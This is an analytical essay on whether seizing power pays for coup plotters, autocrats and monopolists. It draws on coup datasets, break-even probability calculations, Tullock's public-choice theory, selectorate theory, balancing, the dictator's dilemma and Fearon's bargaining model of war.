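# Does seeking power pay? The evidence from coups, autocrats and monopolies

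## What counts as seeking power, and what counts as paying

Power-seeking is action to gain or keep control over people, institutions or resources beyond what others would freely grant. Scholars can most easily study its aggressive forms, in which someone uses force, breaks rules or shuts out rivals. For example, an army unit takes the presidential palace, a president closes the courts, or a company secretly fixes prices with competitors. Political scientists have counted several hundred coups since the Second World War and traced what happened to the rulers who won and lost them. Economists and competition authorities have built similar but less complete records of monopolies and price-fixing. These records matter for how states write constitutions and competition law. They also matter for AI safety, because AI systems learn much of what they know about power from written accounts of such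 cases.

People disagree about whether aggressive power-seeking pays. Some hold that it does, since the prize can be a whole country or market and the odds are far from hopeless. In *Madagascar Military Power Grab Highlights Africa's Coup Problem Beyond the Sahel* (Deccan Chronicle, 2025), John J. Chin, who leads the team behind the Colpus coup dataset, counts 299 successes among 601 coup attempts since 1946. Others hold that it backfires, and they could cite the same article, which opens by observing that people who come to power through a coup often lose it through another. Sceptics reply that the record cannot settle the matter, because the people who tried were the ones who liked their chances. The dispute is partly about facts, but much of it comes from people using "success" to mean different things.

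### Coups, autocrats and monopolists

A coup is an illegal, overt attempt by soldiers or other insiders of the state to remove the sitting leader. In Madagascar in October 2025, an elite army unit under Colonel Michael Randrianirina joined street protests, forced President Andry Rajoelina to flee and took over the government. This definition follows Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). The target must be the chief executive, so a police mutiny over food rations does not count. The plotters must come from inside the state, which rules out the Tanzanian invasion that toppled Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979. They can be civilians. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup in 1962 and failed because he could not win the army's support. Powell and Thyne argue that a soldiers-only definition would leave out failures of this kind and so overstate how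 often coups succeed.

A self-coup is an illegal move by a sitting leader to stay in office or expand power at the expense of courts, parliament or voters. Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, carried one out in April 1992 when he closed Congress with the army's backing. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) distinguishes these sudden moves from incumbent takeovers, in which a leader gains power through gradual, quasi-legal steps, although the two overlap.

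An autocrat is a ruler whom voters cannot remove through free and fair elections. Rafael Trujillo of the Dominican Republic was one, and he kept ruling from behind the scenes between 1938 and 1942, when he was not formally president. An irregular exit is a loss of office by force or the threat of force, as in a coup or revolt, rather than under the country's own rules. In *Introducing Archigos* (2009), Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza class Salvador Allende's fall in Chile in 1973 as an irregular exit rather than removal by a foreign state, because domestic forces carried out the coup, whatever part another country played behind it.

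In business, a dominant firm is one whose market share is so large that rivals put little limit on its prices or terms. Standard Oil, which refined most of the oil in the United States in the late nineteenth century, was a dominant firm. A cartel is a secret agreement among rival firms to fix prices or divide a market. Archer Daniels Midland and several Asian producers ran a cartel in lysine, an animal feed additive, in the early 1990s.

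### Five tests of paying

Whether an attempt pays is a question about the person or firm that makes it. A coup can ruin a country and still pay for the colonel. Even on this narrow view, there are five separate things to check:

1. Winning power: the attempt puts its maker in control.
2. Keeping it: the winner holds on long enough to use it.
3. Leaving it safely: the winner's post-tenure fate, meaning what happens to a leader after losing office, is retirement and not exile, prison or death.
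4. Getting what it was wanted for, which might be money, a policy or protection from prosecution.
5. Doing better than the outside option, meaning what the power-seeker would have had without making the attempt.

Fujimori's career shows that a leader can seize power and keep it for years, yet not leave it safely. His self-coup succeeded at once. TheCollector's *The Rise of the Autogolpe and Why These Inside Coups Succeed* attributes the public's broad support for him partly to Peru's failure to deal with the Shining Path, a guerrilla movement then bombing Lima. He won re-election in 1995 and stayed in office until 2000. After claiming victory in a highly irregular election, he fled abroad amid bribery and human rights scandals. He later spent well over a decade in prison before being released on humanitarian grounds.

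Whether Fujimori achieved his aims is harder to judge. If he wanted a free hand against the Shining Path, he got it, and police captured the movement's leader five months after the self-coup. But detectives had already been tracking him for some time and might have made the arrest anyway. Fujimori's outside option was probably to struggle with a hostile Congress until 1995 and then leave office, because Peru's constitution at the time barred a president from immediate re-election. The self-coup gained him about five more years in office, but he ended up in prison for a long time. TheCollector calls it "an undeniable success", which is fair if success means winning and keeping power, but doubtful if his imprisonment is counted too.

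The same tests apply to firms with small changes. A company that drives out its rivals gains market share, then keeps it or loses it to new entrants. Where a ruler risks exile or imprisonment, a firm risks a fine, a damages claim or a court-ordered break-up, and cartel managers can go to prison. The outside option is the profit the firm would have earned by competing normally, which may already have been large.

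### The break-even odds

A one-in-two chance of success can be a good bet or a terrible one, depending on the stakes. Let *W* be the value of winning, *L* the value of failing and *S* the value of not trying, all as the power-seeker sees them, and let *p* be the chance that the attempt succeeds. The attempt then brings *W* with probability *p* and *L* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worth making when

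*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* > *S*

Multiplying out the bracket and collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*W* − *L*) > *S* − *L*. Winning is better than failing, so *W* − *L* is positive, and dividing both sides by it leaves

*p* > (*S* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*)

The right-hand side is the break-even odds: the chance of success at which an attempt is worth exactly as much as the outside option.

Suppose that winning is worth 10, failing −10 and staying put 0. A plotter then breaks even when the chance of success is (0 + 10) / (10 + 10), or one half. A general who already lives well under the present ruler, and for whom staying put is worth 5, needs a chance of 15/20, or three quarters. An officer who expects a purge, and for whom staying put is worth −5, needs only 5/20, or one quarter. A plot that looks reckless to outsiders may therefore make sense to the people in it.

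The value of winning, *W*, is easy to overstate because it has to include everything that happens after the victory. Suppose ruling and then retiring in peace is worth 10, while ruling and then going to prison is worth −4 overall. If the two endings are equally likely, *W* is 3, and the break-even probability of success rises from one half, its value when *W* is 10, to 10/13, or about 77%. Seeking power can therefore leave people worse off on average even when attempts often succeed, while somebody with little to lose may still gain on average from trying when success is rare.

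The formula should use the particular plot's chance of success, which may differ a lot from the average over past attempts. The values also differ between people in the same plot. A sergeant who joins a colonel's coup may risk execution, as the colonel does, for a much smaller reward.

### What the datasets count

Much of the political evidence comes from four datasets. Powell and Thyne's dataset lists coup attempts, as does Colpus, which Chin, Carter and Wright introduced in *The Varieties of Coups D'état* (2021). The *Coup d'État Project*, from the Cline Center at the University of Illinois, is broader and also includes conspiracies. Archigos lists leaders and how each one entered and left office.

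| Dataset | Years | Entries | What it codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 as first published, with updates since | 457 coup attempts as first published | Success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days |
| Colpus, from Chin and colleagues | 1946 onwards | 601 coup attempts by October 2025 | Success or failure, and the type of coup |
| Cline Center | 1945 to early 2026 | 1,161 events | Realized coup, attempted coup or conspiracy |
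| *Archigos* | 1875–2015 | More than 3,000 leaders | Manner of entry and exit, and fate up to a year later |

Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier lists into a set of 2,141 candidate events, then checked the doubtful ones against newspapers and other records. They removed 171 for which they found no evidence and 167 in which nobody had made an overt move against the leader. They also removed 52 self-coups, so their success rate excludes presidents who seize more power while in office. Goldsmith has compiled 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, along with 90 incidents that did not fully meet the criteria. *Incumbent takeovers* uses a wider category and lists 495 events between 1918 and 2019.

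Under the seven-day rule, the Soviet coup of August 1991 counts as a failure because its leaders deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days before it collapsed. Powell and Thyne concede that the threshold is "somewhat arbitrary". They considered judging success by whether the plotters had installed a government of their choice, but rejected this test because outsiders can rarely establish what plotters wanted. After the 2005 coup in Mauritania, for instance, the leaders held elections and barred members of the military from standing. Powell and Thyne now count control by the plotters' agents as well as by the plotters themselves. When they logged an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, they promised to code its outcome within a week.

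Other researchers define a successful coup differently. The Center for Systemic Peace, which keeps its own coup list, requires the plotters to hold effective authority for at least a month. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) counts a coup as successful, in its data appendix, if the incumbent leader loses power during the event itself. If a junta fell after ten days, Powell and Thyne would still count the coup as a success, but the Center for Systemic Peace would count it as a failure. All of these rules measure whether someone wins power, and at most whether they keep it for a few weeks.

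The Colpus dataset covers illegal, observable attempts by security personnel or civilian officials to seize executive power. Chin treats the Madagascar attempt as having succeeded when Randrianirina claimed the interim presidency. Colpus also separates coups that change the whole regime from those that only reshuffle its leadership. This matters for the outside option, since an insider who replaces the ruler but keeps the regime probably already had a comfortable place in it. Reshuffles are common. The appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* lists 78 successful coups in autocracies between 1970 and 2006, 40 of which left the regime in place.

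The Cline Center's total includes 472 realized coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies. Realized coups make up about 54% of the total if conspiracies are left out and 41% if they are included. Neither figure is clearly right. Some conspiracies were genuine plots that the police stopped in time, and a plotter weighing the odds should count those as failures. Others may never have existed, since governments invent plots to justify purges, and Powell and Thyne exclude plots partly for that reason. Some supposed attempts are suspect too. The appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* flags an attempt as possibly staged when the leader is the only source of evidence and opponents accuse the leader of having arranged it.

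These classifications also change. In successive versions of its dataset, the Cline Center reclassified a December 2022 event in Brazil from attempted coup to conspiracy, and added 66 events after reviewing the cases that Powell and Thyne had discarded.

The Archigos dataset comes closest to testing whether rulers leave safely. Goemans and colleagues identify the person who actually held power in each country and record whether that person left by the country's rules, left irregularly, was removed by another state or died naturally. They then code the harshest thing that happened to the leader within a year of leaving office: nothing, exile, imprisonment or killing. The short window helps tie a punishment to the leader's conduct in office, but it misses later punishments, such as Fujimori's arrest five years after he fell. Leaders who die in office have no post-tenure fate in the data, although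 a natural death in office may be about the best outcome for a dictator who fears prison.

Business has no comparable registry. Researchers work from market shares, company accounts and the files of competition cases, and those files leave out undetected cartels.

Survivorship bias is one of two distortions that affect all these sources. It comes from studying the cases that lasted or won while the failures are missing. Powell and Thyne note in their codebook that three of the 14 lists they merged contained only successful coups, so a success rate calculated from any one of those three would be 100 percent.

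People make an attempt only when they judge their odds good enough, so the recorded attempts are not a random sample of possible ones. This is called selection into attempts. Zhu (2024), in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, therefore models the decision to attempt a coup together with the coup's outcome, instead of estimating the odds directly from the attempts that took place.

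## The case that seizing power pays

The most developed argument that seizing power pays starts from what plotters could personally gain. It comes from Gordon Tullock, an American economist and a founder of public choice, which applies economic reasoning to politics. He set it out in a 1971 article on revolutions and developed it in *The Social Dilemma* (1974) and *Autocracy* (1987). Other scholars later explained how a ruler can hold on to power by paying a few backers, and business writers make a similar case for monopoly. Some people also cite the Spanish conquistadors, who overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires with small forces.

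### Private rewards

Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024), in *Revolutions and rational choice*, give a simple version of Tullock's reasoning. Someone deciding whether to join a revolt faces three possibilities: it will win anyway, it will lose anyway, or the two sides are so evenly matched that one more person tips the result. Let *q* be the chance of tipping the result and *B* what a better government would be worth to this person. If the revolt wins anyway, *B* arrives whether or not they join, so joining adds only *qB*. A private reward *R*, such as a post in the new government, goes only to people who took part. If *p* is the chance that the revolt succeeds with their help, joining adds *pR*. With *C* as the expected cost of injury or punishment, joining pays when

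*qB* + *pR* > *C*

For an ordinary citizen, *q* is tiny. Someone who values a better government at $10,000 and has a one-in-a-million chance of tipping the result gains one cent from the first term, and probably has no prospect of a government post either. A general is in a very different position, and a coup can benefit its leaders while ruining the country. Suppose a coup has an even chance of succeeding if a certain general joins and no chance otherwise. If it succeeds, the general loses $100,000 from the economic damage but gains $1 million from holding office. The expected cost of taking part is $200,000. The general's expected gain is then −$50,000 + $500,000 − $200,000 = $250,000.

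Tullock concluded that most of the masses were "well-advised to remain inactive" in a struggle for power, while most members of the government would be "most ill-advised to remain neutral", as Apolte (2015) recounts in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*. An official who sits out a successful coup may be punished much like one who joins a failed coup. Staying out therefore becomes riskier for senior officials once a plot is under way, and joining can make sense at odds that would otherwise look poor.

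Tullock thought the rebels' backgrounds supported this account. In most revolutions, he wrote, the people who overthrew the government had been "high officials in that government" (quoted in his biography on Econlib, an economics website). If people rebelled mainly to end bad policies, outsiders should overthrow governments more often, because officials rose by cooperating with those policies. But the pattern is weaker evidence than Tullock supposed, since high officials have troops and access to the government, and so would lead most successful revolts whatever their motives.

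He also warned that there is no easy opening for a coup. In a passage from *Autocracy* that Econlib (2009) reproduces, he reasons that a dictator probably knows his subordinates as well as anyone does, so if one of them looks able to overthrow him, the dictator is probably about to remove that person. This lowers the odds that a coup will succeed, but a subordinate who is about to be removed also has less to lose by attempting one.

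Zablotsky (1992), in *A Public Choice Approach to Military Coups d'Etat*, turned Tullock's reasoning into a model of an army officer's choice. An officer who backs a winning coup can expect promotion, and one who helps to suppress it can expect early retirement. If the coup fails, these outcomes are reversed. Civilians have no such personal stake, so those harmed by a coup have little reason to resist it. Zablotsky looked at protests, strikes, riots and political violence around four coups, in Peru, Uruguay, Chile and Argentina between 1968 and 1976, and found no increase at the time of the coups or in the following year. As he acknowledges, people may have been afraid of the new military governments. His model also holds the rewards constant over time, which leaves out the chance that another coup removes the winners.

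Seizing power can make a ruler enormously rich. Zupan (2015) gives estimated fortunes of $15–35 billion for Suharto of Indonesia, $5 billion for Mobutu of Congo and $200 billion for Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, all army officers who took power in the 1960s. Such estimates are rough, and these three men ruled for decades, which most coup plotters do not.

Dempster, Ekelund and Thornton (2023), in *Understanding the timing and outcome of the Russian Revolution*, argue that private costs and benefits help to explain even the October Revolution. Courtois and colleagues question whether private gain drives revolutionaries. They point out that Lenin told young workers in January 1917 that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles, which suggests that he was not expecting a personal reward. But a speech is weak evidence of motive, and a leader who wants power for a cause can also count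 a successful seizure as a gain.

Tullock made one clear mistake because he had a low opinion of crowds. In 1987 he saw little prospect of domestic uprisings toppling the communist governments of Eastern Europe, which began to fall two years later. Apolte explains that each person who protests makes it safer for the next, and past a critical point the protests keep growing on their own. Army commanders may then abandon the ruler, because they could lose their own positions if they order their troops to shoot. Rulers therefore have to worry about more than their inner circle, but the commanders who change sides are still acting in their own interest, as Tullock would expect.

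### How a ruler can govern badly and survive

Winning power is worth much less if the winner cannot keep it. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed selectorate theory to explain how rulers stay in power, and set it out most fully in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003).

In this theory, the selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader, and so some chance of becoming one of the leader's essential backers. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq every adult could vote, so the selectorate was large. But according to *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001), Saddam depended on the Republican Guard and his own clan, so his winning coalition was tiny.

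A leader can reward backers with private goods that only they receive, such as bribes and monopolies, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as the rule of law. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a leader with $1,000 to spend. Spending it all on a public good would be worth $20 to each person in the country. A leader who needs 10 backers can instead give each of them $100, which they will prefer. With 100 backers, each would get only $10, so they will prefer the public good. The two options are worth the same to each backer when there are 50 of them.

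Backers also tend to stick with the present ruler because they may have no place under the next one, a tendency called the loyalty norm. A challenger needs help to take over but can choose a new coalition afterwards. In the simplest version of the theory, a defector's chance of a place in the new coalition is the coalition's size divided by the size of the selectorate. That chance is 1% if a ruler needs 10 people out of 1,000, and 50% if the ruler needs 500. In the second case, a defector who lost their place would still enjoy any public goods.

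This lets the first ruler keep most of the money. Suppose each of the 10 backers looks ten years ahead and values every year equally. A challenger can offer each of them at most $100 in the first year, then a 1% chance of a place in the coalition for the remaining nine years. If the present ruler pays *x* a year for certain, staying loyal is better when 10*x* > 100 + 0.09*x*, so any payment above about $10 a year is enough. The ruler can keep nearly $900 of the $1,000. If the 10 backers came from a junta of only 20 officers, defectors would have a 50% chance of a place and the ruler would have to pay each backer about $18.

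Bueno de Mesquita and Smith turned the theory into advice for rulers in *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011). LessWrong's *Selectorate theory* summarises its five rules: keep the coalition small, keep the pool of possible replacements large, control the flow of revenue, pay backers just enough to keep them loyal, and never take their money to help the public.

A ruler with a small coalition can therefore govern badly and stay in power. Governing well may even put the ruler in danger, if the money for roads and schools comes out of the backers' share. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues wrote that "good policy is bad politics, and bad policy helps leaders stay in office". They compared leaders who delivered peace and fast income growth with leaders whose countries had large black markets in foreign currency, which they took as a sign of favours to cronies.

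| Coalition and record | Years until a 50% chance of still being in office | Years until a 25% chance | Years until a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, growth and peace | 5.0 | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| Small, large black market | 4.0 | 10.0 | 19.0 |
| Large, growth and peace | 4.5 | 8.0 | 12.5 |
| Large, large black market | 1.5 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

A good record is consistently associated with longer tenure for leaders with large coalitions, but the pattern is mixed for those with small ones. Small-coalition rulers whose countries had large black markets were more likely to fall early, but the most durable of them lasted much longer. We can't tell from these figures whether bad policy kept them in office or whether rulers who were already secure felt free to govern badly.

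Leopold II ruled Belgium and the Congo at the same time, under different institutions. In Belgium, where he depended on an elected government, he supported public works and laws to protect women and children. In the Congo, which he owned personally and controlled with a small armed force, he used slave labour to extract ivory and rubber, and as many as 10 million people may have died.

The loyalty norm also makes power harder to seize. A plotter most needs to recruit the ruler's backers, who have the most to lose if the next ruler drops them. So selectorate theory is a better argument for holding power than for trying to take it.

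### The dispute over coalition size

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues built their index of coalition size from existing data on political regimes, and called their measures "crude and primitive". The main objection was to their statistics. Coalition size and democracy tend to rise together, so in their 2003 book they tried to control for democracy by using only the part of it that coalition size did not predict. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that this method attributes their shared effect to coalition size, just as if democracy had been left out of the analysis.

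In one analysis, moving from the smallest to the largest coalition had appeared to raise government spending by 2.3% of GDP, but after the correction it appeared to lower spending by 4.5%. Of the 70 estimates that Clarke and Stone re-ran, 33 either lost statistical significance or became significant in the opposite direction. When they tried a different measure of coalition size relative to the selectorate, only two of 29 results supported the theory.

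In their reply, *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted the statistical criticism but not the conclusion. They ran new tests that controlled for aspects of democracy other than coalition size, and found the predicted effect for 28 of 31 public and private goods. The two sides still disagree about whether coalition size can be separated from democracy in this way. Their exchange was about policies such as health, spending and corruption, so it does not show whether small coalitions keep rulers in office longer.

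### Monopoly as the prize

In business, the reward for gaining power is monopoly profit. Suppose a product costs $6 to make, including a normal return for investors. Competing firms undercut one another until the price is close to $6. A sole seller who charges $10 and sells 100 units makes $400 on top of the normal return.

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, argues in *Zero to One* (2014) that "capitalism and competition are opposites", because competition destroys the profits that capitalists want. In 2012, he notes, American airlines made 37 cents per passenger on an average one-way fare of $178, while Google, with much lower total revenue, kept 21% of it as profit. Thiel adds that a monopolist can plan for the long term, while a firm in a competitive market has to concentrate on surviving. But by monopolies he means companies whose products are so good that nobody offers a close substitute,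 and he excludes illegal bullies and government favourites. His argument therefore shows that a monopoly is valuable, but not that shutting out rivals is a good way to get one.

Tullock pointed out that firms spend money trying to become monopolists. If ten firms each spend $40 pursuing the $400 prize, the winner gains $360 but the ten together gain nothing. According to Econlib, this contest is mostly over government privileges, because private attempts to monopolise a market often increase competition.

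An early lead may be worth fighting for if it becomes permanent. This can happen under increasing returns, where a product becomes more attractive or cheaper as more people adopt it. Network effects are one cause. A telephone, for example, is more useful when more people have one. In a 1989 article on competing technologies, the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how early chance events can then determine which technology takes the whole market.

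Suppose half of all customers prefer product A by $2 and half prefer product B by $2, and that each existing user makes a product worth 10 cents more to the next customer. Customers arrive one at a time in random order. While the two products have similar numbers of users, each customer picks their favourite. Once A is more than 20 users ahead, its extra users add over $2 to its value, so even people who prefer B choose A. Every later customer does the same, and the market is locked in. A firm that foresees this has good reason to sell below cost, or break rules, to get that lead. Political loyalty can shift in a similar way, because officials want to be on the winning side.

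Lock-in benefits whoever gets ahead, however they did it. Arthur's result also depends on the advantage of size continuing to grow and on no better product reopening the competition.

### What the record should show if this is right

If Tullock is right, insiders with troops or high office should make most of the serious attempts, and they should succeed often enough to justify the risk, though that could be less than half the time.

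Selectorate theory predicts that rulers who depend on a few backers will outlast democratic leaders, and that governing badly will do little to shorten their time in office. It makes no clear prediction about what happens to them after they leave office, which also affects how much winning power is worth.

If seizing power pays, dominant firms should keep their market shares and high profits for a long time, especially where network effects are strong. Where firms break the law to get those profits, as cartels do, the gains should exceed the fines.

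## The case that power-seeking backfires

People who think power-seeking backfires can agree with Tullock that power is worth having, but they argue that taking it aggressively provokes reactions that shrink the gain. Other people unite to resist, a feared ruler can no longer tell friends from enemies, fighting destroys part of the prize, and monopoly profits attract competitors. In the break-even formula, resistance lowers *p*, the chance of success, while fear and competition lower *W*, the value of winning. If the power-seeker could have negotiated a good deal, the outside option *S* is also better than it looks.

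### Resistance

In international relations, states balance when they ally against a strong or threatening state, and bandwagon when they join its side. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, quotes a summary of the balancing view by Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of the balance of power: "In international politics, success leads to failure." Walt (1985), in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*, argues that a state that allies with the dominant power has to trust in that power's continued goodwill, so it is safer to stop a would-be conqueror early, alongside partners who are too weak to dominate their own allies.

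Walt also argues that states respond to threats more than to strength. In his theory, a state looks more threatening the more powerful it is, the closer it is, the greater its capacity to attack and the more aggressive its intentions seem. An openly aggressive bid for power should therefore provoke more resistance than a quiet one. Schweller credits the theory with explaining why the winning coalitions in both world wars grew larger than they needed to be.

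The main objection is that states often side with the likely winner. Schweller argues that scholars missed much of this because they defined bandwagoning as giving in to a threat. States balance to protect what they have, but many bandwagon to get something they want, even when nothing threatens them. Napoleon relied on success to attract support, and thought that "only conquest can enable me to hold my position". Such support may disappear after the first serious defeat.

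Resistance can also come late. Robert Kaufman, one of Walt's critics, points to the slow response of the Western democracies to Hitler. Walt replies that Hitler's intentions were unclear before the Munich agreement of 1938, and that the democracies reacted vigorously after March 1939. By then Germany had taken Austria and much of Czechoslovakia without war. By 1945 a much stronger coalition had destroyed the regime.

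*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010), a study of alliances over the last five centuries, found that European states frequently formed coalitions against a would-be hegemon, meaning a state close to dominating the rest. Coalitions against the leading sea power were much rarer, and states allied with it more often than against it. Levy and Thompson explain this by arguing that sea powers mostly want access to markets, while land powers threaten their neighbours' territory. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson, 2007) reports from their earlier research that even on land, great powers did not systematically balance against a leading state that was still far from hegemony. This evidence suggests that balancing is common against states that come close to dominance and look likely to take what others have. That is a narrower pattern than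 the "seemingly ironclad rule" Layne described in 2006, that other great powers always defeat hegemons.

It is unclear how far this carries over to politics within a country. An army commander who hears of a coup has perhaps a few hours to choose a side, so there is little time to organise a coalition and good reason to join the likely winner. A president who gathers power over several years gives opponents more time to organise, although each step may seem too small to fight over.

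### The dictator's dilemma

A ruler who has overcome all open resistance may still be insecure. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe argues that dictators cannot know whether people worship them sincerely or because they have to. The Roman emperor Nero was proudest of his lyre playing and often entered musical contests. A judge who valued his life would have praised Nero however he played, so Nero could not tell whether the praise was sincere.

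The more people fear a ruler, the less they will say against him, so he knows less about who might turn on him. Wintrobe concluded that a more powerful dictator has more reason to be afraid. In a later summary of the theory, Wintrobe (2001) explains that repression alone is therefore not enough, and dictators also have to win some real support.

Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist ruler of Romania, seems to have misjudged his support in this way. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes how he addressed a crowd in Bucharest in December 1989, apparently expecting the cheers he had received there in 1968. The crowd jeered, and he and his wife were dead within four days.

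Gehlbach and colleagues then question Wintrobe's conclusion. Repression hides discontent, but it also gives the ruler security forces that can stop a revolt. In their model, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether the ruler is popular. Both see a public signal, such as a cheering crowd. A popular ruler always gets cheers, and an unpopular one gets them with probability *q*, which rises with repression. If the ruler is popular with probability *a* to begin with, then after hearing cheers both sides put the chance at

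*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*q*)

The ruler can call out the security forces, which always works but has a downside for the ruler, which is smaller in a more repressive state. If the ruler doesn't call them out, the opposition decides whether to rise up, and an uprising succeeds only if the ruler really is unpopular.

Suppose the ruler starts with a 40% chance of being popular, holding power is worth 1, and the opposition loses 0.2 by rising up. The opposition then rises whenever it sees more than a 20% chance that the ruler is unpopular. The table uses illustrative figures to show what happens after a crowd cheers the ruler, at three levels of repression.

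| Repression | Chance of cheers for an unpopular ruler | Chance the ruler is popular, given cheers | Cost of calling out the forces | Ruler's best choice | Ruler's risk of losing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 87% | 0.9 | Do nothing | None, as nobody rises |
| Moderate | 50% | 57% | 0.5 | Do nothing and hope | 43% |
| Severe | 90% | 43% | 0.1 | Call out the forces | None |

The moderately repressive ruler is in the most danger here. Public cheering is too unreliable to deter the opposition, but calling out the forces still has enough drawbacks that the ruler prefers to risk going without them. The severely repressive ruler has even worse information but survives by calling out the forces, even though they may not be needed. So greater repression does not always make a ruler less secure. Gehlbach and colleagues also find that partly free elections can help the ruler, because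 a win persuades the opposition that the ruler may really be popular, even if there was some fraud.

The model assumes that the security forces always obey, which favors dictators. But Romania's army changed sides the day after Ceaușescu's speech. Protecting against disloyalty also has drawbacks. In a survey of research on autocracies, Egorov and Sonin (2026) list common ways dictators try to survive, including giving loyalists jobs that require competence and restricting the media even though this makes the bureaucracy less efficient.

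Fear also makes it harder to leave office. A ruler who has jailed and killed opponents will have enemies who want revenge, and some ousted leaders end up in prison or dead. A successor can promise an amnesty, but may have good reason to break it once the old ruler no longer commands the army. The ruler may therefore cling to office even when both sides would prefer a safe retirement.

### What fighting wastes

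In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states ever fight when a deal could spare both of them the losses of war. His answer applies to many other struggles for power.

Imagine two sides in dispute over something worth 1 in total, such as a piece of territory. If they fight, the first side wins everything with probability *p*, and fighting costs the sides *c*₁ and *c*₂. The first side expects *p* − *c*₁ from a fight, so it should prefer any peaceful share *x* larger than that. The second side expects 1 − *p* − *c*₂. It would keep 1 − *x* under a deal, so it prefers the deal whenever *x* is less than *p* + *c*₂. Both sides therefore do better with any split in which

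*p* − *c*₁ < *x* < *p* + *c*₂

Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width is *c*₁ + *c*₂, the total that fighting would waste. If *p* is 0.6 and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are both 0.1, the range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. A 60/40 split gives the first side 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it would expect from fighting, and the second 0.4 instead of 0.3.

Suppose the first side currently holds only 0.3. Winning a fight would be worth 0.9 after costs, and losing would be worth −0.1, so its break-even chance of winning is (0.3 + 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1), or 40%. With a 60% chance of winning, it would do better on average by fighting than by keeping its current share. But if it could negotiate a share of 0.6, the break-even chance would rise to 70%, and it would do better by negotiating.

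Power can still bring large gains in this model. If the first side can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand and both sides know all the numbers, it can get a share of almost 0.7 without a fight, more than twice what it had before. The waste comes from using force, so a credible threat may avoid it.

The result depends on three assumptions: there is some true chance that each side would win, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the sides can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon gives two main reasons why rational parties may still fight.

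One is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not, and has a reason to exaggerate or hide them. Before their war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not explain its war plan without spoiling it.

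Uncertainty can make it rational to risk a fight. In the example above, suppose the first side thinks there is a 70% chance that its opponent's losses from fighting would be 0.3, and a 30% chance that they would be only 0.1. The opponent would accept a demand of just under 0.7 in either case. It would accept a demand of just under 0.9 only if its losses would be 0.3, and would otherwise fight, which is worth 0.5 to the first side. The larger demand therefore yields an average of about 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. This is more than the smaller demand yields, so the first side makes the larger one and accepts a 30% risk of war.

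The other reason is that the sides may be unable to trust each other's promises, which Fearon calls a commitment problem. He compares it to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a shoot-out but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that attacking first raises the first side's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.75, and that being attacked first lowers it to 0.45. The first side will now attack unless its share is more than 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65. The second side will attack unless the first side's share is below 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, so no split satisfies both.

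Coup plotters are probably often in this position because they depend on surprise, and a colonel who opened negotiations by revealing the plot would invite arrest. Shifts in power cause a similar problem. A general who expects to lose influence next year may act now, because the ruler cannot credibly promise to keep treating the general well once it is safe to stop.

Fearon argues that rivals could in principle bargain even over prizes that look impossible to divide, such as a presidency, by taking turns, drawing lots or paying one another off. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems too. Rivals could agree to a lottery for the presidency, for example, but the loser might refuse to accept the result.

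Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines whether a particular dispute ends in war. Fearon deliberately sets aside leaders who benefit from war while others bear the losses, although he thinks such cases are very important in practice. A coup leader who ruins the economy may be such a leader, since much of the damage falls on other people.

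### Competitors and monopoly profit

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that monopoly profits attract the innovations that eventually end them, a process he called creative destruction. The most dangerous rival to an established firm is usually one with a new product, technology or way of organising the business. Department stores and supermarkets, for instance, threatened small shopkeepers more than other small shops did.

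The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a newcomer can also have more to gain from innovation than a monopolist does. A monopolist that earns $400 above the normal return gains only $100 by introducing a new product that would earn $500 and make its old one worthless, while a newcomer gains the full $500.

The incentives reverse when the newcomer offers only a close copy. Suppose competition would leave each firm with $100. The newcomer then gains $100 by entering, but the monopolist loses $300, so it would be willing to spend up to $300 to buy the newcomer or shut it out. Schumpeter's argument is therefore most convincing for big innovations that the monopolist cannot buy or block.

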